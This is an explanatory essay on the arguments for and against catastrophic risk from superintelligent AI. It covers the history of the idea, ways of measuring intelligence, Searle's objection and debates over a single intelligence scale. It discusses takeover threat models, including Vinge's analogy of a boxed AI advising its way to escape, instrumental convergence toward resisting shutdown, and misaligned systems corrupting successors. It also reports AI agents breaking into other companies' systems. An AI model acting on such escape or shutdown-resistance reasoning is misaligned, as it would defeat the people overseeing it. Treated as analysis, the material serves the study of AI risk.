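# Artificial minds that exceed human cognitive capacities: the arguments for concern and how well they hold

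## The concern and where it came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines artificial superintelligence as a hypothetical AI system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many researchers and philosophers think that building one could end in catastrophe. People have stayed in charge of earlier inventions partly because none could out-think them. When a boiler explodes or a drug turns out to be poisonous, engineers and doctors work out what went wrong and do better next time, without the boiler or the drug working against them. A machine better than people at planning, persuasion and invention might stop them from correcting their mistakes. The concern applies even if the machine is not conscious and hates no one, as long as it is very good at reaching its goals and those goals differ from what people want.

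### Basic terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets these numbers automatically. It gives the model examples to predict or tasks to attempt, and after each round it shifts the numbers slightly towards a better score. Developers choose the data and the scoring but not the individual numbers, and they cannot simply read the numbers to find out what the model will do in a new situation.

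An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps to reach a goal. A program that compares flights, fills in the forms and pays for a ticket is an agent, but one that only lists flights is not. Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers, or people in general, want. "Goal" and "pursue" here describe how a system behaves. A chess program pursues checkmate in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to it, whatever the opponent does.

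Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is about as capable as a typical person at most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is much more capable than that. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss could occur even if people survive, if they never regain the power to decide what happens to them.

The AI systems of December 2026 differ a great deal from the chatbots of 2023. They work as agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and have proved theorems that had resisted mathematicians for decades. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) review the year since the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a piece of the same name. They report that by March 2026 Anthropic had a model, Mythos, with the hacking ability of a nation-state,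 and that in July agents at OpenAI broke into other companies' systems. The three want AI development stopped and choose events that support their case, but people inside the industry describe AI's abilities in similar terms. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by AI company employees, that the leading laboratories are "very close to AI that can exceed even the best people" by almost any measure. Current systems are still uneven, far above human level on some tasks and below it on others.

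### History of the idea

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, described the prospect of machines surpassing human intelligence in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He proposed starting with a fairly simple machine and educating it. A schoolmaster with no detailed knowledge of its inner workings would teach it using two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain, and the machine would make choices by looking up how similar ones had turned out. Modern training by reward follows much the same plan. Turing ended by supposing that such machines were possible and considering the consequences of building them. He thought "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". He referred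 his listeners to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a people who had destroyed their machines for fear of being supplanted. Turing did not explain why more capable machines would end up in control, or what they would do with it.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, proposed a mechanism by which machines could outstrip people. The paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine," and is not mainly a warning. Its best-known passage, which Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine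 could design better machines than people can. Good inferred that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. As Ord points out, this inference assumes, without stating it, that the process repeats, with each system building a better successor.

The technology site Gizmodo is too generous in calling the passage "a simple and elegant proof". The definition guarantees that the first such machine designs better machines than people can, but not that the second improvement comes as easily as the first. If the difficulty of finding better designs rises quickly enough, the explosion stops.

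Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo and Ord both leave out that condition when they quote him, although most of the later debate is about whether anyone can meet it. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date but closer on the design, which he expected to include "vast artificial neural circuitry", as today's leading models are artificial neural networks.

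Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought that Good had described runaway machine intelligence but had not pursued its worst consequences. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, Vinge (1993) predicted that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. He used "singularity" for the point at which existing models of the future stop working. He wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees".

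Vinge also gave reasons why control would fail. He compared a machine locked away and used only for advice to a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that led to escape. Building strict rules into the machine would fail too, he argued, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. He expected competition to defeat legal bans as well, since a country that forbade the work would only ensure that another got there first. These are analogies and conjectures, and Vinge admitted he had little else to go on. He allowed that superintelligence might never arrive, for instance if single neurons do far more computing than most researchers supposed. None had appeared by 2023, thirty years after his paper,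 though his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) explained in detail why a machine's goals might clash with human ones, using two claims that have been central to the discussion since. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent system need not be kinder. Instrumental convergence holds that agents with very different final goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If both are true, a system with a harmless-sounding goal could still compete with people for resources they need and resist being switched off.

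In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, traced the risk to ordinary engineering practice. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective and build it to achieve that objective as fully as it can. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, so a sufficiently capable machine will achieve the stated objective at the expense of whatever they left out. Russell proposed building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. The book mattered partly because of Russell's standing in the field, since many AI researchers had until then regarded the subject as philosophy or science fiction.

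### The public statements

The worry reached a general audience in May 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of the three leading AI companies: Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement gives no probability and doesn't ask anyone to stop doing anything, which helps explain why people who disagreed about much else signed it.

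The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* asks for much more, calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports the project. The institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, launched the statement on 22 October 2025. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) names Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon among the signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Russell also signed, according to the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The announcement's long list of notable supporters includes none of the three company heads who had signed in 2023. Russell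 described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

Counts of the signatures vary. The Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 on launch day. The counter on the statement's website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from the same petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's index of open letters gives 134,015, apparently the most recent figure. A signature doesn't necessarily show that the signer believes in the risk of extinction, because the preamble lists economic obsolescence, loss of freedom and dignity, and national security among the reasons for concern, and a person could sign for any of them.

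During 2026 the concern spread further within companies and governments. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Their stated reason was that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, much as Vinge had predicted. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). The same month, Hinton, Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned of an intelligence explosion (Stan, 2026, *The window for action may close*), and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned of "irreversible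 loss of control" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). So many informed people are unlikely to be worried about nothing, but their number does not establish whether their reasoning is sound.

### The argument in steps

Authors arrange that reasoning in different ways. Most versions contain the following steps.

1. Machines can exceed human cognitive capacity broadly, and not only at narrow tasks such as chess.
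2. They may do so soon, and by a wide margin.
3. Capability brings power: a system that is much better at cognitive tasks can gain the ability to change the world around it.
4. The goals of such systems may conflict with ours.
5. People may be unable to correct the systems once the conflict shows.
6. The chance of an existential catastrophe is therefore high enough to matter now.

The second step also bears on step 5, because rapid progress would leave less time for correction. Ord argues that AI which improves AI would speed up the growth of capabilities relative to safety research and society's ability to respond. Larger jumps between successive models would also deprive people of the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems, and a single misaligned system could deliberately corrupt all of its successors.

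Defenders differ over how strong the conclusion is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues similarly that AI ability has no ceiling at human level and that advanced systems would pursue goals, but the wrong ones. It concludes that human extinction is the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Step 6 requires much less, only that each earlier step is likely enough that the product of their probabilities is not negligible. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first five steps has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it. The chance that all five hold is then about 33 percent. At 50 percent each, it falls to about 3 percent, which most people would still consider high for a catastrophe of this size. To defeat the argument, a critic has to show that at least one step is very unlikely or that several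 are rather doubtful.

The main critics attack different steps:

- Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, rejects step 2, on the ground that writers have worked out what a superintelligence would do without showing that anyone is on the way to building one.
- The philosopher David Thorstad also rejects step 2, but his target is the wide margin: he expects improvements to become harder to find as AI advances.
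- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reject step 3, because they think power depends on access and adoption, which people and institutions can control.
- The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects step 4 and sees no reason why intelligence should bring a wish to dominate.

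## What it means to exceed human mental capacity

The first step of the argument is that machines can broadly exceed human cognitive capacity. The phrase "smarter than humans" leaves open which tasks count, which humans the machine has to beat, and what tools each side may use. These choices can decide whether a machine qualifies. *What is AI superintelligence?* (Salim, 2024) gives the example of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, which made pictures that 99 percent of people could not draw or paint but also gave its figures mutant hands, an error no person would make. It ranked near the top of the human range at making pictures overall, but near the bottom at getting hands right.

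### Tasks, people and tools

People who write about "human-level" machines have different humans in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several of the standards in use. A common one in expert surveys is that a machine can do most human jobs no worse than "a typical human". This is ambiguous for jobs such as surgery, which a typical surgeon can do but a typical person cannot. A much harder standard is to match the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. An intermediate standard is to match a well-educated adult. On a scale based on that standard, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with serious gaps in basic abilities such as long-term memory.

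The most detailed proposal for choosing the tasks is Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It divides thinking into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition. For each faculty, a system would be tested on tasks it hasn't seen before, as would a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms. A system could then score above 99 percent of people at reasoning and below half of them at learning.

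Even a perfect profile would not show how a system compares with the most capable humans. A system that beats 990 people in a sample of 1,000 may still lose to the best mathematician in a country of millions, and Burnell and colleagues accept that such a result would need further scrutiny. They also report that few good tests exist yet for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

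Tools also make the comparison harder. Today's systems come with search engines, calculators and the ability to run programs. Burnell and colleagues admit that crediting the system with all of these is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent on picking up a calculator. A test of memory for historical events becomes a test of searching if the system can look up the answers. Burnell and colleagues still prefer to test the whole system, because companies often do not disclose its parts and nobody uses the parts separately. They argue that the people in the comparison should at least have the same tools. The whole system is clearly the right thing to measure when judging danger, since it acts on the world with whatever tools it has.

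### Grades of superhuman ability

Under Bostrom's tentative definition, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds" human performance in "virtually all domains of interest". This excludes systems that vastly surpass people in only one area, which Bostrom calls "domain-specific" superintelligences. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) counts Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as an example. The definition is less clear about which people a system must surpass, and by how much. "Human" performance could mean that of an average person, the best specialist or a large organisation, and "greatly exceeds" has no number attached.

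Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent* (2016), grades performance one domain at a time:

- Subhuman: worse than most people.
- Par-human: about as good as most people, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than everyone most of the time, and better than most people all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than everyone by a significant margin.
- Optimal: as good as it is possible to be.

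Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" because people can already do some tasks as well as they can be done. Two careful players of tic-tac-toe always draw, so no machine can beat a careful person on the board. It could do better only by going outside the game, for instance by sabotaging its opponent.

Yudkowsky's superintelligence can still make mistakes, but not ones that people can predict. It may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms the Sun contains, but nobody could correctly predict that its estimate will be 10 percent too low because hydrogen atoms are light, since it would already have accounted for that. Likewise, if a person can think of a plan that would serve the machine's goal better than the one it chose, then either the machine does not meet the definition or the person has misunderstood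 its goal. This definition is stricter than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", because a single blind spot that people could exploit would disqualify the system.

Definitions of this kind describe an end state, so they are little help in classifying systems that fall short of it. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) therefore rates a system's performance separately from its generality, the breadth of tasks it covers. An "emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. Compared with adults who have the relevant skill, a "competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the scheme's principles include judging systems by their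 capabilities rather than the processes behind them, and counting a system's potential even if nobody has deployed it.

The examples show why generality needs its own axis. In the original table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo are rated virtuoso, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the chess program Stockfish are rated superhuman. All four are narrow, and general systems ranked far lower. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel report in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) that general systems of around 2024 were only "emerging" on this scheme.

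That rating is out of date. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, mention an AI-generated proof about the equations of fluid flow and the conversion of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They describe current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough. It is difficult to say exactly which level these models have reached, because the levels depend on choices the scheme leaves open. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the scheme does not fully specify how percentiles correspond to levels and has no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests.

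Outperforming every individual human is also a weaker standard than it sounds, because companies regularly do things that no individual can, such as designing and building an airliner. Genewein and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, therefore require a superintelligence to reliably outperform large organisations on virtually every task. Their comparison is with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, as many as in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The superintelligence must also be faster, by a factor of perhaps ten or more. With 20,000 experts, that means doing better than 200,000 person-years of expert work in about a year. One reason for setting such a high standard is that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of copies working in parallel, which makes it hard to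 compare with one person.

The definition limits the human experts to 2010 technology so that the standard stays fixed. People can do more with better tools, so a standard that allowed the latest technology would rise every year. In the extreme case, the experts could build a superintelligence and have it do the task, and then, by definition, no machine could ever exceed them. Genewein and colleagues judge that experts could not build one in ten years with 2010 technology. They do not argue the point at length, but it is plausible because the current wave of AI has depended on chips and methods that came later.

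They also consider defining superintelligence by human obsolescence. A system would qualify if it did as well alone as it did with a large group of people. They reject this definition for two reasons. It could set a much higher bar than the first, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might go on contributing long after machines had overtaken unaided experts. It also invites misunderstanding, because people would be far from obsolete even if they could add no useful thinking. Someone would still have to direct the system towards results that people find worthwhile.

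The 2010 standard is useful for marking progress, but it does not directly measure danger. People trying to correct a misbehaving system would have the tools of their day, including other AI systems, so they might be able to cope with a machine that easily beats the experts of 2010. A machine far below the standard could also be dangerous if it excelled at one thing, such as breaking into computers. Yudkowsky similarly says that many of the problems of keeping AI under control should appear before full superintelligence, so assuming superintelligence is usually enough to produce a problem but rarely necessary.

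### The Legg-Hutter score

The standards described so far all measure machines against people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that there is no reason to treat human performance as the natural reference point. It proposes measuring how quickly a system learns important new tasks, including tasks that people cannot do. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already tried to define intelligence without reference to people, using a formula. They reviewed psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

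An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and wins the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a capable agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, puzzle or practical problem fits this pattern. An agent's score is its average performance over all of them:

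Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(m)) × V(π, m), summed over every environment m

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses the next action from what has happened so far. Υ(π), the Greek letter upsilon, is its score.
- m is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, m) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in m, a number between 0 and 1.
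- K(m) is the Kolmogorov complexity of m: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no such shortcut.
- 2^(−K(m)) is the weight of the environment in the average. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, since infinitely many environments cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones because preferring simple explanations is itself part of intelligence. Nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer is scored as wrong on intelligence tests.

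The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised some years earlier. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world it is in, with the weights in the formula as its initial probabilities. After each observation, it lowers the weights of environments that made that observation unlikely and raises the others. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward, averaged over all the environments by their current weights. Because the score is also an average over environments, a specialised agent may still do better than AIXI in a particular one.

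No one can build AIXI, because no program can calculate K, the Kolmogorov complexity, for every environment. Programs can approximate AIXI and come closer with more computing power, though Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of it to improve steadily. They treat AIXI as the theoretical upper end of the scale, with superintelligent machines somewhere below it. Because AIXI is a way of learning, they say it should be compared with a method of training models rather than with a finished model.

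A weakness of the formula is that the length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. In the same way, the length of a recipe depends on which words the cook already knows. Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest programs on one reference machine are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Their weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. On a second machine the lengths are 3, 2 and 1 bits, so the weights are reversed.

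| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight, first machine | Weight, second machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.125 | 0.5 |

On the first machine, agent A scores 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.55, and agent B scores 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5375. B does better in two of the three environments, but A scores slightly higher overall because it does better in the one with the most weight. On the second machine, B leads by 0.725 to 0.2875. The agents behave the same way in both cases, so which one counts as more intelligent depends on the choice of reference machine.

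Legg and Hutter knew that K depends on the machine but thought the effect was small. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by running a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most the length of that program. But the weights are powers of two, so a small change in K can change them a lot. In the example, a change of 2 bits multiplies one weight by four and divides another by four. A translation program of 100 bits, about thirteen characters of text, could change a weight by a factor of roughly 10^30.

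Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine. They take an AIXI tuned to one reference machine and define an environment that gives no reward forever after AIXI's first action, and full reward forever after any other first action. On a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, that AIXI scores close to 0 and any agent that starts differently scores close to 1. By a related construction, any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter call the score "entirely subjective".

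These reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. A defender of the score could ask for a natural one, but nobody has found an agreed test of naturalness. One attempt was to look for the machines that other machines can most easily imitate, but it failed because the calculation never settles on an answer. Another option is to require a short translation to some standard computer, but then someone has to choose the standard computer.

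Even with a sensible choice of machine, the score would have another problem. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), it depends almost entirely on how an agent performs in environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. An agent could therefore score highly while doing badly at most tasks that people would call hard.

So the formula cannot show that a particular machine has overtaken people. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call it a theoretical definition, unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Genewein and colleagues do not apply it literally either. They take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum, so no sharp line has to separate human-level AI from superintelligence. Some critics, however, deny that any single scale of intelligence exists.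 Genewein and colleagues also suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could include only tasks of current and future human interest. That would bring the measure closer to what people care about, but someone would again have to judge which domains are "domains of interest", a question Bostrom's definition left open.

### Whether the concern needs a mind

Legg and Hutter's score depends only on how an agent acts, and Morris and colleagues deliberately ignore the processes behind a capability. A machine could be superintelligent by either standard without understanding anything. The philosopher John Searle thought this lack of understanding removed the danger.

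Searle had argued since 1980 that running a program is not enough for understanding. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. The person may answer perfectly without understanding any of the answers, and Searle held that the same is true of a computer. In October 2014 he applied this view to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a review called *What Your Computer Can't Know*. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the threat of artificial intelligence* (2014) explains that the review relies on a distinction between things like mountains, which exist whatever anyone thinks, and things like money, which exist only because people treat them as such. Searle put computation by machines in the second group, because a machine's electrical states count as calculation only for the conscious people who interpret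 them. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that books, computers and temperature gauges contain information only in a derivative sense.

Searle concluded that Deep Blue had not literally played chess, because it was not conscious of playing. He thought superintelligent computers would likewise have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". He did not rule out conscious machines, but thought that building one would require duplicating what the brain does, as an artificial heart pumps blood, rather than just modelling it on a computer. He granted that a computer need not be conscious to fly aeroplanes or win at chess. But he thought that for a superintelligence to be hostile, "it is important that the malicious motivation should be real". He accepted that people could program robots to kill, but thought computers would not set out to do it on their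 own.

The concern does not depend on malice, however. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made this reply in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), noting that Bostrom's book explicitly makes no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality", meaning thoughts that are really about something. MIRI also quotes Russell, who wrote that the main worry was not consciousness but "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". Software has already caused harm without having motives. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost the firm $440 million. MIRI also imagines a person trapped on a giant chessboard where Deep Blue steers robotic pieces that can crush people. The danger to that person depends on how good the machine is at winning, not on whether it meets a philosopher's definition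 of a chess player.

John Searle wrote that when the inner processes are wrong, "the behavior that results is irrelevant". The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2014) replied in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that this is backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour. Google worked hard to make its self-driving cars safe, and would have had to do so whether or not the cars had thoughts.

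In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the mathematician Olle Häggström points out that Searle accepted that a program might in principle reproduce the complete outward behaviour of a human brain, and he uses this concession against him. Such a program would contain structures that play the role of beliefs and desires, which Häggström calls "z-beliefs" and "z-desires", with "z" for zombie, to leave open whether any experience lies behind them. If a person can form a new desire to wipe out humanity, the copy can form a new z-desire to do so, and act on it in the same way.

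Häggström also gives the more ordinary example of chess programs, which adjust their own settings by playing many fast games against themselves. One may come to value having both rooks on the same file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to, and will then manoeuvre to get them there. Searle would have to call this a z-desire and the resulting play z-play, but the program would still beat its opponent.

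This answers Searle's objection, though it proves less than Häggström suggests. The chess program shows that a machine without consciousness can acquire aims that nobody gave it. Whether a much more capable machine would acquire aims dangerous to people depends on how developers train it and what its final goals are. Searle's argument is more useful as a warning against the common mistake of predicting a machine's behaviour from human feelings such as resentment or pride. MIRI gives the same warning.

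Consciousness would matter to the danger if a machine needed it for the necessary abilities, such as planning well enough to threaten people. MIRI allows that this is possible, since nobody knows what consciousness does in people or why it evolved. But Searle could not easily make this argument after accepting that a program might copy everything a person outwardly does. AI systems have also already done much of the planning and proving that people once thought required a conscious mind.

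Consciousness clearly matters to what people would owe the machines. Bostrom set aside whether a superintelligence would be conscious when defining the term but said, in a passage that Erler and Müller quote, that the question might matter greatly for some moral questions. MIRI compares the case with bears. People can predict what bears will do and stay safe around them without knowing whether they are conscious, but the answer affects how people ought to treat them. With machines the numbers could be very large, because developers can copy a digital system together with its memories, and a single superintelligence might run as millions of copies. If the copies can suffer, then copying, pausing or deleting one may wrong someone. A measure of capability cannot settle whether a system is conscious, since two systems could behave identically and earn the same score while only one of them feels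 anything.

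## Whether intelligence can be ranked on one scale

People who warn about superintelligence often rank minds on a single scale, with mice near the bottom, people higher up, and future machines as far above people as people are above mice. Some critics reply that no such scale exists. If they are right, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and nobody can work out what a future machine could do by extrapolating from Einstein's intelligence. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score does not settle the dispute, because its rankings depend on an arbitrary choice of weights.

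### Intelligence as a mechanism

Steven Pinker made the objection in *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), an exchange with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker defined intelligence as "the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment". By this definition, the same behaviour can be intelligent or stupid depending on the goal and the environment. A strategy that is intelligent for a basketball team trying to win is stupid for one trying to lose, and a strategy that works under professional rules may fail under college rules. Pinker concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments. He suggested that it would not matter whether the best driving program was also a good babysitter, and he expected "just better and better gadgets" rather than a superintelligence.

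Aaronson admitted that he could not define general intelligence and instead gave the example of a program that says whatever Einstein would have said but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later. Together with equally fast versions of other great scientists and writers, it would soon dominate the world's intellectual life. If thinking is a kind of computation, such programs are possible in principle, so whether anyone can build a superintelligence is an engineering question rather than a philosophical one.

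Pinker answered that "in many areas Einstein was no Einstein". Einstein was less impressive on quantum physics, and he proposed a world government to prevent war. Thinking faster would only have led him to the same poor advice sooner. Pinker added that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster would hardly help. Scientists also have to wait for particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials. A project with nine years of thinking and one year of experiments would still take just over a year if the thinking were a thousand times faster.

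Aaronson had a good reply to the point about searching, which is that the simulated Einstein already has Einstein's talent for picking out promising theories, and the speed adds to it. Pinker's point about experiments is stronger, but how much it matters depends on the field. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and someone looking for flaws in software can test an idea in seconds. Even the ten-year project finishes almost ten times sooner.

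The debate continued a month later in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (Aaronson, 2022), with a question about IQ. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency in a single number called *g*, for general intelligence. Pinker has long defended *g* as a measure of differences between people, so the question was why the scale should not extend upwards to machines. He compared *g* with a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars. Cars with powerful engines may also tend to have good sound systems, but the rating doesn't explain how an engine works, and no engineer could use it to design a supercar. He also compared superintelligence with Superman, whom nobody should expect to meet even though anyone could recognise him.

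Aaronson pointed out that anyone who makes this comparison gives up part of the objection. If people could recognise a superintelligence, the idea makes sense, and the remaining question is whether one could physically exist. He saw no reason to think the human brain is near the physical limit. The width of the birth canal and the energy supply restricted its size, and it did not evolve to do advanced mathematics.

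Pinker declined a challenge from the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander to a public debate, and replied in September 2026 with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). In it, he again criticises treating intelligence as a quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to dull people, clever people and then AI. He argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and not others, and that it can know only what observation and experiment have revealed.

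This is a good argument against omniscient machines but a weaker one against very capable machines, because nothing in Pinker's definition prevents one mechanism from attaining a great many goals in many different environments. Later developments have also undercut his expectation of separate gadgets. He wrote in 2022 that no one was using GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to answer email or write legal briefs except to show off the program. Single models now do both, and they also write software and prove theorems.

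### Too many dimensions

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) accept that some systems are more general than others, but they object to adding up a system's abilities into one total. Doing so would require dividing all thinking into types of task, deciding how much each type counts, measuring performance on each and choosing a formula for combining the results. Each step involves choices that could reasonably be made differently. A system with an intelligence of 3.56 by one sensible method might get a very different number from another equally sensible one.

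Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes a great deal of processing, as engineers found when they tried to make computers do it. A measure of intelligence that ignores vision leaves out a large part of what human brains do. But if vision is included, it has to be weighted against other abilities, such as solving verbal puzzles, and no fact about nature determines the weights.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also do not think that human performance is a neutral standard. People have small working memories and are slow at arithmetic. They cannot sense electric fields in water as some fish do, and almost all of their plans would fail in the deep sea or in interstellar space. Treating the human pattern of strengths as "general" intelligence favours the things one species happens to do well.

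Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who distinguishes superintelligence from "savant" systems, which are far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. Schneider counts today's chatbots as savants, and thinks it is a mistake to expect AI to become like a normal person before it becomes something greater. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree, and call AI a "strange intelligence" because its pattern of strengths and weaknesses is unfamiliar to us. They think very capable savants are much more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything, because people should keep some advantages as long as brains and computers work differently.

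That prediction is less well supported than their argument about totals. Chess programs work very differently from a grandmaster's brain, yet they have no weakness at chess that a grandmaster can reliably exploit. A machine designed differently from a brain will probably have a different pattern of abilities, but it could still exceed humans in every one of them.

Some systems can also be ranked without combining their abilities into a single score. If one system does at least as well as another at every task, and better at some, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close to this, since it requires exceeding humans in virtually all domains. So a superintelligence in his sense could exist even if intelligence has thousands of dimensions. Ranking is harder for systems that do better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, as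 all current systems do.

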